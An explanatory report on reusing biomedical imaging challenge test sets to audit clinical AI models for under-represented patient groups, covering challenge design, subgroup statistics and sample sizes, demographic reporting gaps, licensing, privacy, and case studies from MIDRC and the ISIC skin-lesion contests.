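# Biomedical imaging challenges as test data for auditing clinical AI in under-represented populations

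## How an imaging challenge works and what an audit needs

A biomedical imaging challenge is a public contest in which organisers score algorithms for one medical imaging problem on the same test images. The problem might be to outline a brain tumour on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, or to decide whether a photographed mole is a melanoma. Universities and companies enter teams, and a published leaderboard ranks their algorithms by score. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues counted 249 such challenges between 2018 and 2023 in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025). Some have contributed to medical practice. For example, MammoScreen, a mammography program cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge.

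A hospital may serve an under-represented population, meaning a group that is rare or absent in the data developers use to build and test their models. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to whether a particular model works for that hospital's patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears) fell by as much as 24% when researchers tested models on outside data, although sensitivity to disease stayed above 85% in most of those tests.

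To get its answer, the hospital needs an audit, which tests a fixed model to find out how well it works and for whom it fails. The expensive part is the held-out test set, a set of labelled cases that developers cannot see and have not used to build or choose a model. Challenge organisers routinely produce such sets. Whether a set is suitable for an audit depends on how the organisers put it together and what they do with it.

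### From patient scans to a leaderboard

A challenge may contain several tasks, such as outlining the liver on a CT scan or outlining the kidney, each with its own scoring and ranking. Within a task, a case is the data an algorithm needs to produce one result, often a single patient's scan.

Organisers begin by collecting scans. *BIAS*, a reporting guideline for challenges (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), asks them to describe two groups of people at this point. The target cohort is the people on whom doctors would eventually use the algorithm, and the challenge cohort is the people who supplied the images. In the guideline's example, the target cohort is healthy people in Germany who attend screening, and the challenge cohort is healthy white men who volunteered for one study. An audit using only those men's images could not test how well the algorithm works for women or for men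 who are not white.

Annotators then label the images, for example by outlining a tumour or assigning a diagnosis, and organisers score the algorithms against these reference labels. Reinke and colleagues found a median of two annotators per case. Experts took part in the labelling in 47% of tasks, and for 74% of tasks the organisers published nothing on how far annotators disagreed with one another or with themselves.

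Organisers split the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets. Teams build their algorithms on the training set, check their progress on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. The median sizes of these sets in Reinke and colleagues' survey were 288, 80 and 102 cases.

Organisers take test-phase entries in one of two ways. Under result submission, teams download the test images without the labels, run their algorithms on their own computers and send back the outputs. Teams can look at the images or adjust the algorithm until the outputs seem right. Under algorithm submission, teams hand in runnable software, usually in a container that includes everything the program needs, and the organisers run it on hidden images. Result submission accounted for more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021, but by 2023, 75% of tasks required algorithms or code.

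*On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (Meine, Mou and colleagues, 2025) says the main advantage of the newer method is that participants never see the test data, so they cannot cheat or overfit to them. However, a team that can submit many times can still overfit by learning from its scores, which is known as leaderboard overfitting. Packaging also lets a hospital with strict privacy rules run an algorithm on its own images without sending them out.

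Some challenges rank the entries twice. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on the validation cases. Teams use these scores to make final adjustments, so the validation cases no longer provide an independent measure of performance. The final leaderboard uses the test cases. Organisers often average the scores of individual patients to produce it, which can hide poor performance on a small group. On a scale from 0 to 1, an algorithm that scores 0.90 for 95% of patients and 0.50 for the other 5% averages 0.88 and ranks above one that scores 0.87 for everybody.

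What happens to the test set after a challenge varies. Some challenges end at the official close, others return each year in altered form, and 31% of those in Reinke and colleagues' survey went on accepting entries after the close. If organisers publish the test labels, any later model may have trained on them, and an auditor will struggle to prove that it did not. If they close the platform, the data may become unavailable. For 8% of the tasks with interpretable licences, the organisers had declared a licence for data that nobody could obtain any more.

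The best test set for an audit stays secret but remains usable. Grand Challenge, a non-profit platform run from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, tests algorithms on secret data. It also hosted two Project AIR challenges, on estimating bone age and finding lung nodules, which came closer to an audit than most contests do because they tested products already on the market.

### What an audit asks of the data

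An audit tests one version of one model, including its decision threshold. Most diagnostic models output a score, which the threshold turns into a yes or a no. A hospital that tries several thresholds on its test images and keeps the best has tuned the model on the test, so the result will overstate the model's performance. In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) therefore call for the threshold to be justified and fixed in advance. Their 15 principles concern screening programmes, but most apply to any imaging audit. Challenges have a comparable safeguard in registration. The *Special Interest Group for Biomedical Image Analysis Challenges* of MICCAI, the society behind the field's main conference, requires organisers to post a challenge's design before it runs.

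The images should come from the whole target population. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend taking patients consecutively or at random. A set of only obvious cancers and obviously healthy people leaves out the doubtful cases common in daily practice, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A local test set, drawn from the hospital, region or population where doctors will use the model, meets this requirement almost by definition.

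External validation, which means testing on patients from institutions that supplied none of the training data, meets an audit's needs only if those institutions resemble the one being audited. The test data must also be independent of the training data. In screening, the same people return every few years, so a later scan of a training patient can end up in the test set. Independence is harder to ensure for challenge entries because participants tend to add their own images to the supplied training data, as *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) reported.

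A single average for the whole hospital is too coarse. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at several hospitals into those who resembled the model's development data and those who did not. Results were markedly worse for the dissimilar patients in every case, and at three of the hospitals those patients made up a substantial share. The ordinary validation figure was a weighted average of the two groups, so it did not show how well the model performed in either. To find such groups, an auditor needs each patient's age, sex, scanner type and, where the law allows, ethnicity, but most challenge organisers do not report even the sex of their patients.

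An audit needs to check the labels as carefully as the model. If the reference label is a human reader's opinion, a model that correctly detects something the reader missed will be scored as wrong, as Chalkidou and colleagues point out for diabetic eye disease. The problem gets worse when label quality differs between groups. If one group's labels come mostly from biopsies and another's mostly from quick readings by a trainee, the difference in labelling may create an apparent performance gap between the groups or hide a real one.

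The test set has to stay secret after the first test. Each time a developer tries another version on the same cases and keeps the better one, the set loses some of its value as evidence. Chalkidou and colleagues would allow only a few versions of a system to be tested on the same set, and would have the rule for choosing them written down beforehand.

### Sensitivity, Dice score and Hausdorff distance

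For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the measure that matters most to a sick patient is sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model detects:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, so even a large test set gives an imprecise estimate of it if few of the patients are ill.

When the algorithm draws an outline, the usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted region A and the expert's region B:

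Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray speck far from the tumour barely changes the Dice score but greatly increases the Hausdorff distance, so many researchers use a version that drops the largest 5% of distances.

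The choice between the Dice score and the Hausdorff distance can create a subgroup gap or conceal one. If an algorithm outlines a spherical tumour 1 mm too small all round, the Dice score is 0.92 for a tumour with a radius of 20 mm but 0.59 for one with a radius of 4 mm. The Hausdorff distance is 1 mm in both cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore consider Dice suitable for large structures such as organs and unsuitable for small lesions. Even if the algorithm traces every boundary equally well, Dice will make it look poor for a group whose tumours doctors catch early and good for a group that reaches hospital late, with large tumours.

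### Local performance and the subgroup gap

People often use evidence that a model works at a hospital to answer whether it works worse there than elsewhere, or the reverse. A hospital can answer the first question with a local test set and a standard it considers good enough, such as 90% sensitivity. If the model reaches 80%, it misses one diseased patient in five, and the hospital can decide on that basis whether to use it.

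The same 80% does not show that the model performs worse on these patients than on others, because it may score 80% everywhere. The developer's published 95% may come from a hospital with clearer images and more advanced disease, in which case any model, and perhaps any radiologist, would do worse on the local patients because their cases are harder. Measuring a subgroup gap requires a comparable second group, with similar disease and severity, the same labelling rules and preferably the same kind of scanner.

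Researchers can correct some mismatches in existing test data. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared groups by age, sex, race and imaging view within a test split of 33,394 chest X-rays, and rebalanced the test data so that differences in disease prevalence would not be mistaken for differences in model performance. But rebalancing on prevalence does not correct for differences in severity or image quality, and few challenge datasets record enough information to adjust for those.

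The decision to deploy a model should depend on how well it performs locally, because a model can be equally bad for everyone, or somewhat worse for one group and still far better than the care that group gets now. The gap in performance between groups matters when deciding whether the developer has a defect to fix.

### Why equal performance in one hospital may not hold in another

A subgroup gap depends on both the model and the patients it is tested on. If a developer has already audited the model and found no gap between groups, that finding may not hold for the patients on whom the software is later used.

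A model's sensitivity in group *a* is P(model flags the image | patient is diseased, group *a*). For a fixed model, this depends only on the distribution of images from diseased patients in that group. If that distribution is the same at a second hospital, and the same holds for group *b*, then both sensitivities carry over and so does the difference between them. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) states formally that the gap in error rates is stable if the model's inputs are statistically independent of the site, given diagnosis and group. A different scanner or later referral of patients is enough to violate this condition, and there is no reason to expect sensitivity to change equally in both groups.

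Schrouff and colleagues then tested a real case. They trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. On 1,924 held-out cases from the same service, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, and anyone would have passed the model as fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia the difference was 12.86 points. (Accuracy here means that the right condition was among the model's three best guesses.)

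The team looked for the cause and found that the Colombian and US data differed in nearly every respect. The Colombian patients were older. Among women over 65, eczema and psoriasis were less common in Colombia, and actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion, was more common. For one diagnosis in older women, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States. Because the accuracy measure pools all conditions, the change in disease mix could have widened the gap without any change in the images.

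The same is true of chest X-rays. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a model trained on data from Stanford to recognise X-rays that show nothing wrong, so a false positive is a sick person declared healthy. At Stanford, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points, which was not significant. In data from Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. From Stanford to Boston, it rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

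Yang and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They trained thousands of models on the Boston data and tested them on X-rays from other institutions, covering 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. Models with better overall performance in Boston reliably had better overall performance elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as consistently. In five of the 16 combinations, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was some guide to fairness elsewhere, but a hospital cannot know in advance whether its own case is one of these.

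A hospital therefore has to test on its own patients, and expert labels cost money that hospitals in poorer regions may not have. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes attempts to estimate performance gaps between groups without local labels, using automatic indices of the quality of an algorithm's output. These indices work for certain tasks, and a hospital could use them to decide where to spend a small labelling budget, but they can hardly establish whether a model is safe.

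### What twenty patients can show

Suppose a challenge has a generous 400 test cases, and 5% of the patients belong to the subgroup of interest. That makes 20 people. If 30% of them have the disease, sensitivity is measured on only six patients. If the model misses two, its sensitivity in the subgroup is 4/6, or 67%.

A confidence interval shows how little this means. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, over many repeated samples, 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. Several formulas exist, and André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared them on 24 imaging tasks. For simple proportions in samples of 25 or fewer, the Wilson interval came closest to its promised reliability. With *p* the observed proportion, *n* the number of patients and *z* = 1.96, it is:

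[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four out of six, this gives an interval of 30% to 90%. The so-called exact method, whose intervals André and colleagues found needlessly wide, gives 22% to 96%. Under either method, the model might be excellent for this group or miss most of the group's cancers.

Good news would be just as empty. Had the model found all six, the Wilson interval would still reach down to 61%.

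Comparing the subgroup with the other 380 patients is also inconclusive. Of those 380, 114 have the disease, the same 30% rate as in the subgroup. Suppose the model detects 103 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. That is 24 points higher than in the subgroup, but an interval for the gap built from the two Wilson intervals runs from −1 to 61 points, so the data are compatible with no gap.

How many patients would be enough? Let the sensitivity be 90% in one group and 80% in the other, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With *p̄* = 0.85 as the average of the two, the standard formula for the number of diseased patients in each group is:

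*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

If the hospital only wants to know whether local sensitivity falls below a fixed 90%, about 86 diseased patients from the subgroup are enough, because a fixed benchmark has no sampling error. If 30% of the subgroup has the disease and the subgroup makes up 5% of the test set, including 86 such patients requires about 5,700 cases in total, and including 199 requires about 13,300. In Reinke and colleagues' survey, the median test set for a classification task had 200 cases.

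| Diseased patients in the subgroup | Found by the model | 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity | Total test cases, at a 5% share and 30% disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 30–90% | 400 |
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% | 1,333 |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | 3,333 |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | 6,667 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% | 13,333 |

Few researchers estimate the sample size they need beforehand. Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which only two of 171 papers on medical imaging AI gave such an estimate.

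The last column assumes that organisers include the subgroup in whatever proportion it turns up, but they could instead draw the whole test set from that population, which would take about 290 patients to get the 86 positives. Where the disease is rare, Chalkidou and colleagues suggest a hybrid design that includes every consecutive patient who has the disease and a random sample of those who do not. This gives many more cases for estimating sensitivity, but a narrower range of patients without the disease for estimating specificity.

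Outlining tasks need fewer cases to audit, because every patient with a tumour contributes a Dice score, which carries far more information than a single hit or miss. André and colleagues found that a confidence interval 0.1 wide typically took about 50 cases for outlining and about 250 for classification. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so 20 patients would give an interval for the mean Dice score roughly 0.16 wide. That is narrow enough to detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.60 but not one from 0.90 to 0.85. Test sets of about 20 cases are common. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) found a median of 21 cases in the independent test sets it surveyed, and only three of the 21 papers with such a set reported a confidence interval or standard error.

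## Who is in challenge datasets

Even a very large test set cannot show how a model performs on patients who are not in it. The most complete evidence on who is in challenge datasets comes from Reinke and colleagues, who examined 458 tasks from challenges that ran between 2018 and 2023. The latest version of their survey, from November 2026, reports 249 challenges in the abstract and 241 in the methods. Thirty observers collected the information from public websites and papers. Two people coded each challenge independently, and a senior researcher resolved their disagreements.

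### Where the images come from

Of the tasks, 70% used data from the United States, while only 1.3% used data from South America and 1.0% from Africa. Reinke and colleagues compared each continent's share of the challenge data with its share of the world's population in 2020:

| Continent | Share of world population | Share in challenge data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% | 15.9 |
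| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% | 7.91 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.35 |
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% | 0.48 |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% | 0.06 |

The shares in challenge data add up to 184%, presumably because one task can use images from several places, so all the ratios are too high. Rescaling the shares to total 100% lowers Africa's ratio to 0.03 and North America's to about 9.

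Even the few tasks with African or South American data may be of little use for an audit there. The survey gives the typical test set size for each country where organisers stated how many cases came from it. No organiser stated this for Brazil, Chile or Argentina, the only South American countries listed. The only figure for Africa is 60 test cases, under an entry that names no country. If all 60 patients had the disease and a model found 54 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 80% to 95%.

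The country a dataset comes from is only a rough guide to who its patients are. A US dataset may include enough Black or Hispanic patients to audit a model for those groups in US hospitals. It is much less useful for auditing a model in a Lagos hospital, where the scanners, the referral patterns and the stage at which doctors find a disease may differ. BraTS-Africa, which uses brain scans from Nigeria, is one of the few challenges that address this problem.

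The median task used images from a single centre. When all of a task's images come from one hospital, the training and test patients share the same scanners and doctors. A high score then shows that the algorithm works at that hospital, but it is not external validation for an algorithm trained on the task's data.

The choice of imaging method also favours rich health systems. Among tasks that used MRI, CT or ultrasound, 58% used MRI and 7% used ultrasound. In US practice in 2016, MRI made up 13% of these scans and ultrasound 47%. Reinke and colleagues had no worldwide figures for comparison, but the mismatch is probably larger in countries where MRI scanners are scarce. A clinic that relies on ultrasound will find few challenge test sets from any country that suit its equipment.

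In *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), researchers in Latin America, called for wider geographic representation in public datasets, including international databases with patients from low-income countries. They suggested that other countries could copy *All of Us*, a US programme that recruits volunteers from many different groups. They explained that this is hard because patients have to consent, specialists have to label every case, and some conditions are too rare to supply enough examples. People who cannot afford care may never have a scan, so a dataset from an under-represented country can still miss its poorest patients.

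### What organisers report about the patients

Organisers reported the sex distribution for 30% of tasks. They gave a detailed age distribution for 5% and partial age information, such as the mean, for another 26%. They did not describe the study population for 41% of tasks, and they gave no clinical information, such as diagnosis or treatment history, for 40%.

An auditor can score a model on a subgroup only if these attributes are given for each case. If a paper states only that 48% of the patients were women, an auditor cannot calculate the model's sensitivity in women without knowing which images came from them. The share of tasks that an outsider could audit by sex is therefore probably below 30%.

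However, an attribute missing from the documentation may still have been recorded. The observers used only public sources, some incomplete or out of date, and could not inspect the organisers' files. Medical image files usually have fields for the patient's sex and age, though de-identification may have emptied them. A hospital interested in a particular test set should ask the organisers before ruling it out.

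Where organisers reported sex, 52% of patients were female on average, so the main problem seems to be missing documentation rather than missing patients. Children, however, also seem to be missing from the data. Only 19% of tasks reported a minimum age, and in at least half of those no patient was younger than 19.

Other gaps make even an overall score hard to interpret. For 49% of tasks, organisers did not report how they selected cases, so a reader cannot tell whether doubtful cases were included or removed. For 43%, they did not name the scanner or other device. A model may do badly on one group because of the scanner that group's hospital uses rather than because of the patients, and an auditor cannot tell which without knowing the scanner type.

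Only 19% of tasks had an adequate description of how organisers split the data. If they divided the images at random, scans of one patient may be in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient prevents this. Splitting by hospital also tests whether the algorithm works at a hospital whose data were not used to train it. Many organisers may have split their data properly, but outsiders cannot check this without an adequate description.

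*Medical imaging data science competitions should report dataset demographics* (Garin, Parekh, Sulam and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much smaller study, found similar gaps in 23 competitions. According to the University of Maryland's *AI in Medical Imaging Could Magnify Inequities* (2023), an account from the lead researchers' institution, 61% of the competitions included no demographic data and none evaluated the algorithms for bias. Most of the rest recorded only age, sex or both. Just one dataset also included race, according to a figure caption in the Radiological Society of North America's release *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025).

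Neither study covers what organisers have done recently. Reinke and colleagues stopped at 2023 because challenge papers can appear more than a year after the event. They are now revising the BIAS reporting guideline to add items on representativeness, demographics and fairness. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published STANDING Together, a broader set of recommendations that call for the creators of health datasets to be more open about limitations and biases. More than 350 people from 58 countries voted on the drafts, according to *Data Fit for Health Equity*. Better reporting would help auditors find usable test sets but would not add patients to them.

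### Who organises contests and sets their terms

*AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* (Luitse, Blanke and Poell, 2025) covers 118 contests that ran on Grand Challenge and Kaggle between January 2017 and May 2022. Most organisers were in the United States, Western Europe and China, and most of the data came from hospitals in those regions.

Cost is one likely reason. A Kaggle contest typically cost its organisers between $85,000 and $200,000, including prize money. Grand Challenge charged at least €5,000, plus cloud computing and storage, and could limit submissions if a contest went over budget. The Grand Challenge fee alone would probably not stop a large public hospital in a poorer country from hosting a contest, but the hospital would also have to pay experts to label the images.

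Kaggle also influenced what organisers measured. It let them choose one metric from a list of common ones, and charged extra for a custom metric. A single metric decides the ranking, but organisers who know their patients' attributes can still break the results down by group after the contest. For audits, then, Luitse and colleagues go too far when they argue that this arrangement leaves no room for scoring groups of patients separately.

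Organisers who described their data as diverse usually meant that the scanners and image resolutions varied, and they seldom specified race or gender. One exception was AIROGS, a contest on detecting glaucoma from photographs of the retina. It used about 113,000 images of 60,000 patients of various ethnicities from around 500 sites, and kept about 11,000 of the images as a closed test set. The organisers obtained the images by working with EyePACS, a company that provides services to blindness-prevention programmes. Working with a partner that already screens a varied population may be the cheapest way to build a varied test set. AIROGS also attracted participants from 51 countries, but this did not make the patients in its data more diverse.

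### Reusing a challenge's test set

A hospital that finds a suitable test set also needs permission to use it. Reinke and colleagues found licence and access terms with no obvious inconsistencies for only 20% of tasks. Another 20% were "pseudo-open": organisers presented the data as open but restricted them in practice, for instance by requiring their own approval despite an open licence. A further 38% had potentially non-compliant terms. The most common faults in this group were different licences for the same data on different pages (20% of tasks) and no licence at all (16%). Without a licence, all rights remain with the owner by default under copyright law.

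These categories describe what organisers had published, and the researchers did not assess whether any particular use would be unlawful. But a hospital's lawyers may refuse to allow the use of a dataset because its licence is unclear. The hospital could write to the organisers, but they may have changed jobs. Reinke and colleagues cite research in clinical epidemiology which found that authors who promise data on request hardly ever provide them.

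Some licence problems matter less for auditing a model than for developing one. For 18% of tasks, the licence forbids derivative works, and lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is one. A hospital that only runs a finished model on the images can largely ignore that dispute, but it may breach the licence if it shares a version of the dataset with added demographic labels or corrected reference outlines.

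Where a platform still accepts algorithm submissions, the hospital can submit the software for scoring and may not need the images. But a commercial vendor would have to agree to package its product for the platform, and the hospital would receive only the scores that the organisers chose to calculate. These can't include scores by ethnicity if the organisers never recorded it.

### A chest X-ray challenge with recorded demographics

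The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US image repository, shows that organisers can do much better. It publishes about 80% of its images and holds back 20% for testing algorithms, using a sampling method that balances patient demographics between the two parts (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023, *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*).

MIDRC ran a challenge in which algorithms scored lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 24. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* reports that three annotators scored each of 1,267 X-rays for the validation and test sets. The organisers then discarded 256 to match the demographic distributions, leaving 197 for validation and 814, one per patient, for testing.

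In *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025) used the test set to compare the best models of nine teams across groups defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. They measured how closely each model's scores agreed with the radiologists' and, separately, how well it detected moderate or severe disease. Eight of the nine models, all except the winner, agreed significantly less with the radiologists for patients in at least one of the age groups over 75 than for those aged 50 to 64.

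The winning model did less well on detection. The researchers counted a difference in sensitivity of more than 10 percentage points as bias, and by that standard it was biased in three of 12 comparisons. The runner-up, with almost the same overall score, was biased in none. Seven of the nine models were more than 10 points less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients. In the worst case, one model's sensitivity was 26 points lower for patients under 30 than for those aged 50 to 64, with a 95% interval from 9 to 48 points.

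The finding about Black patients is weaker than it looks. The test set included 137 of them. If about a third had moderate or severe disease, as in the whole set, their sensitivity figure depends on about 47 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of 10 points. All nine models were tested on the same patients, so the same gap in seven models is not seven independent findings. Drukker and colleagues also did not correct for the many comparisons they made. A hospital with many Black patients would have good reason to test these models further before concluding that they are unsafe.

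The test set also contained two American Indian or Alaska Native patients and three Pacific Islanders, too few to score. A sample that matches the population will usually include few patients from small groups, so to audit a model for these patients, organisers would have to include far more of them than their share of the population.

### Privacy and demographic labels

Recording more about patients can put their privacy at risk, which Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest may be why so many public datasets lack the attributes an audit needs. Removing the name from a scan offers little protection if the file also gives the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and rare diagnosis, because a neighbour or employer might recognise the combination. The risk is greatest for the patients an audit most needs to find. The MIDRC test set, for example, includes only two American Indian or Alaska Native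 patients, so anyone who knew that an acquaintance was one of them could narrow the search to two records.

RSNA recommends recording at least age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity. It also warns that broad categories can hide problems, since a model may miss disease more often in one Asian ethnic group than in another. Splitting "Asian" into Korean, Indian and other groups would reveal such a gap, but each group would contain fewer patients, which makes them easier to identify and the estimates less precise.

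Keeping the attributes with the organisers can reduce the risk. When participants submit algorithms, the organisers can run each model on the hidden images, calculate results by group and publish only the group results, leaving out groups with very few patients. Participants and hospitals never need to see an individual's ethnicity. The organisers still have to protect the sensitive records they hold.

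Another proposal is to estimate the missing attributes. Models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray even though doctors cannot, so leaving race out of a dataset does not fully conceal it. RSNA describes methods that use such predictions to calculate an upper limit on the performance gap between groups when patients' groups were not recorded. Outside medicine, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) presents a working system that combines probabilistic estimates of race and ethnicity with privacy protection.

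Estimated demographics are a poor substitute for recorded ones when auditing a model on a rare group. If a predictor wrongly assigns 2% of 1,000 patients to a group that has 20 members, at least half of the patients it puts in the group do not belong there. A low upper limit can reassure a hospital, but a high one may reflect a poor predictor as much as a poor model. Guessing patients' race also creates sensitive data about people who may never have agreed to it.

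European law has recently made recording easier. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new article lets providers and deployers of AI systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must secure the data and limit its reuse. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

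It is unclear how much this helps challenges. An organiser who neither sells nor uses an AI system may not count as a provider or a deployer. The article also requires the data to be deleted once the bias has been corrected, but an organiser would want to keep a good test set to audit later models.

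## Skin-lesion challenges and dark skin

The best-known dermatology contests long left out skin tone. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which works to improve melanoma diagnosis, held its first contest in 2016, and its public archive became the standard material for skin-cancer classifiers. Most of the images are dermoscopic, meaning a doctor photographed the lesion through a magnifying lens that removes surface glare. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a review from July 2026, notes that mainstream models still rely heavily on the ISIC archive and on HAM10000, a collection from Vienna that ISIC used in its 2018 contest.

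### What the contests up to 2020 recorded

The first contest had 379 test images, 75 of them melanomas, according to *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*. The 2020 test set had 10,982 images from Barcelona, Vienna, Athens, New York, Sydney and Brisbane. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* reports that 3,308 teams competed and that the winning algorithm, ADAE, reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.949. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

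ISIC supplied patients' age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. *DermDiff* (2025) points out that the metadata for the 2016 to 2020 contests contain no skin-tone information. An auditor could compare age groups or sexes, as *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) did with images from the archive, but could not calculate how many melanomas a model missed on dark skin.

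Adding the labels later would not have helped much, because few of the patients seem to have had dark skin. Dermatologists usually describe skin by Fitzpatrick type, which runs from I (always burns, does not tan) to VI (never burns). In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the type from an image. It placed 0.9% of the 33,126 training images from the 2020 contest in types V and VI. At that rate, the test set would contain about 100 such images, and only some would show a melanoma.

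The estimate may be too low, because when Benčević and colleagues tested the network on 64 people of known skin type, it rated type VI skin 0.85 types too light on average. But even if every image it placed in type IV belonged in V or VI, the share would be only 6.5%. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) estimated 7.94% for a different set of 17,728 ISIC images, using the average colour of skin pixels, a much less reliable method.

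### The 2019 test of unfamiliar cases

ISIC's contests could expose failures that the organisers had planned to test for. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 contest, in which teams received 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images came from the same two cities and from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. The organisers deliberately included images of scars, eczema, infections and other conditions absent from the training data, and the algorithms were supposed to put these in a ninth category.

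Combalia and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of an algorithm's accuracy on each diagnosis. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images, which came from an earlier benchmark, and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to reflect everyday practice. A likely reason for the drop is that the Barcelona images varied more in quality. An unfamiliar hospital was not the cause, because Barcelona had also supplied training images.

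Unfamiliar diagnoses lowered accuracy further. Across all submissions, median accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on Barcelona images of familiar diagnoses, and 42% once the unfamiliar ones were included. The top 25 algorithms put only 11% of the unfamiliar cases in the right category, no better than guessing among nine categories. They classified 47% as cancer, although most of these patients had harmless conditions, so a clinic that relied on the algorithms would have done many needless biopsies. In a separate comparison on 1,269 test images, 18 dermatologists recognised 26% of the unfamiliar cases, while the algorithms recognised 6%.

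The organisers could also break down the results by any labelled feature. For example, the top algorithms recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment. Nobody had labelled the patients' skin tone, so the organisers could not make the same comparison for dark skin.

An auditor reusing ISIC test sets has to check that they are still independent of the training data. Cassidy and colleagues found duplicate images across training and test sets in the archive, according to *Skin Lesion Classification Using Dermoscopic Images and Clinical Metadata Insights* (2025). Combalia and colleagues report no overlap within the 2019 contest, but ISIC reused HAM10000 from one year to the next, so an auditor needs to compare the test images with the training data from every edition. The 2019 test labels may not be secret either. ISIC lists them as unavailable, but *Adaptive class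 rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026) describes taking them from official files.

### Later ISIC editions

For its 2024 contest, ISIC replaced dermoscopy with small crops from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body. The final test set contained 370,704 lesions from 935 patients in Australia, Europe and New York, but only 342 of the lesions were cancers. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) lists age, sex, body site and hospital as the basic patient data, but again not skin tone. The organisers supplied automatic colour measurements, including the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin. An auditor could try to estimate skin tone from these, but the hospitals used different lighting, which changes how dark a patient's skin looks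 in a photograph. Kurtansky and colleagues advise testing the models on local patients before using them in a new setting.

ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* has a test set of 479 hidden lesions, each shown in a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image. It does record skin tone, on a six-level scale from very dark to very light, but it ranks entries by a single score averaged over 11 diagnostic categories. The rules include no score by skin tone.

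ISIC could calculate such a score from the data it holds, but it would mean little for the darkest skin. ISIC says most of the patients had mid-range skin tones. Benčević and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of the 5,240 lesions in the matching training set were on skin of type V or VI. If the proportion were the same in the test set, it would contain about three such lesions.

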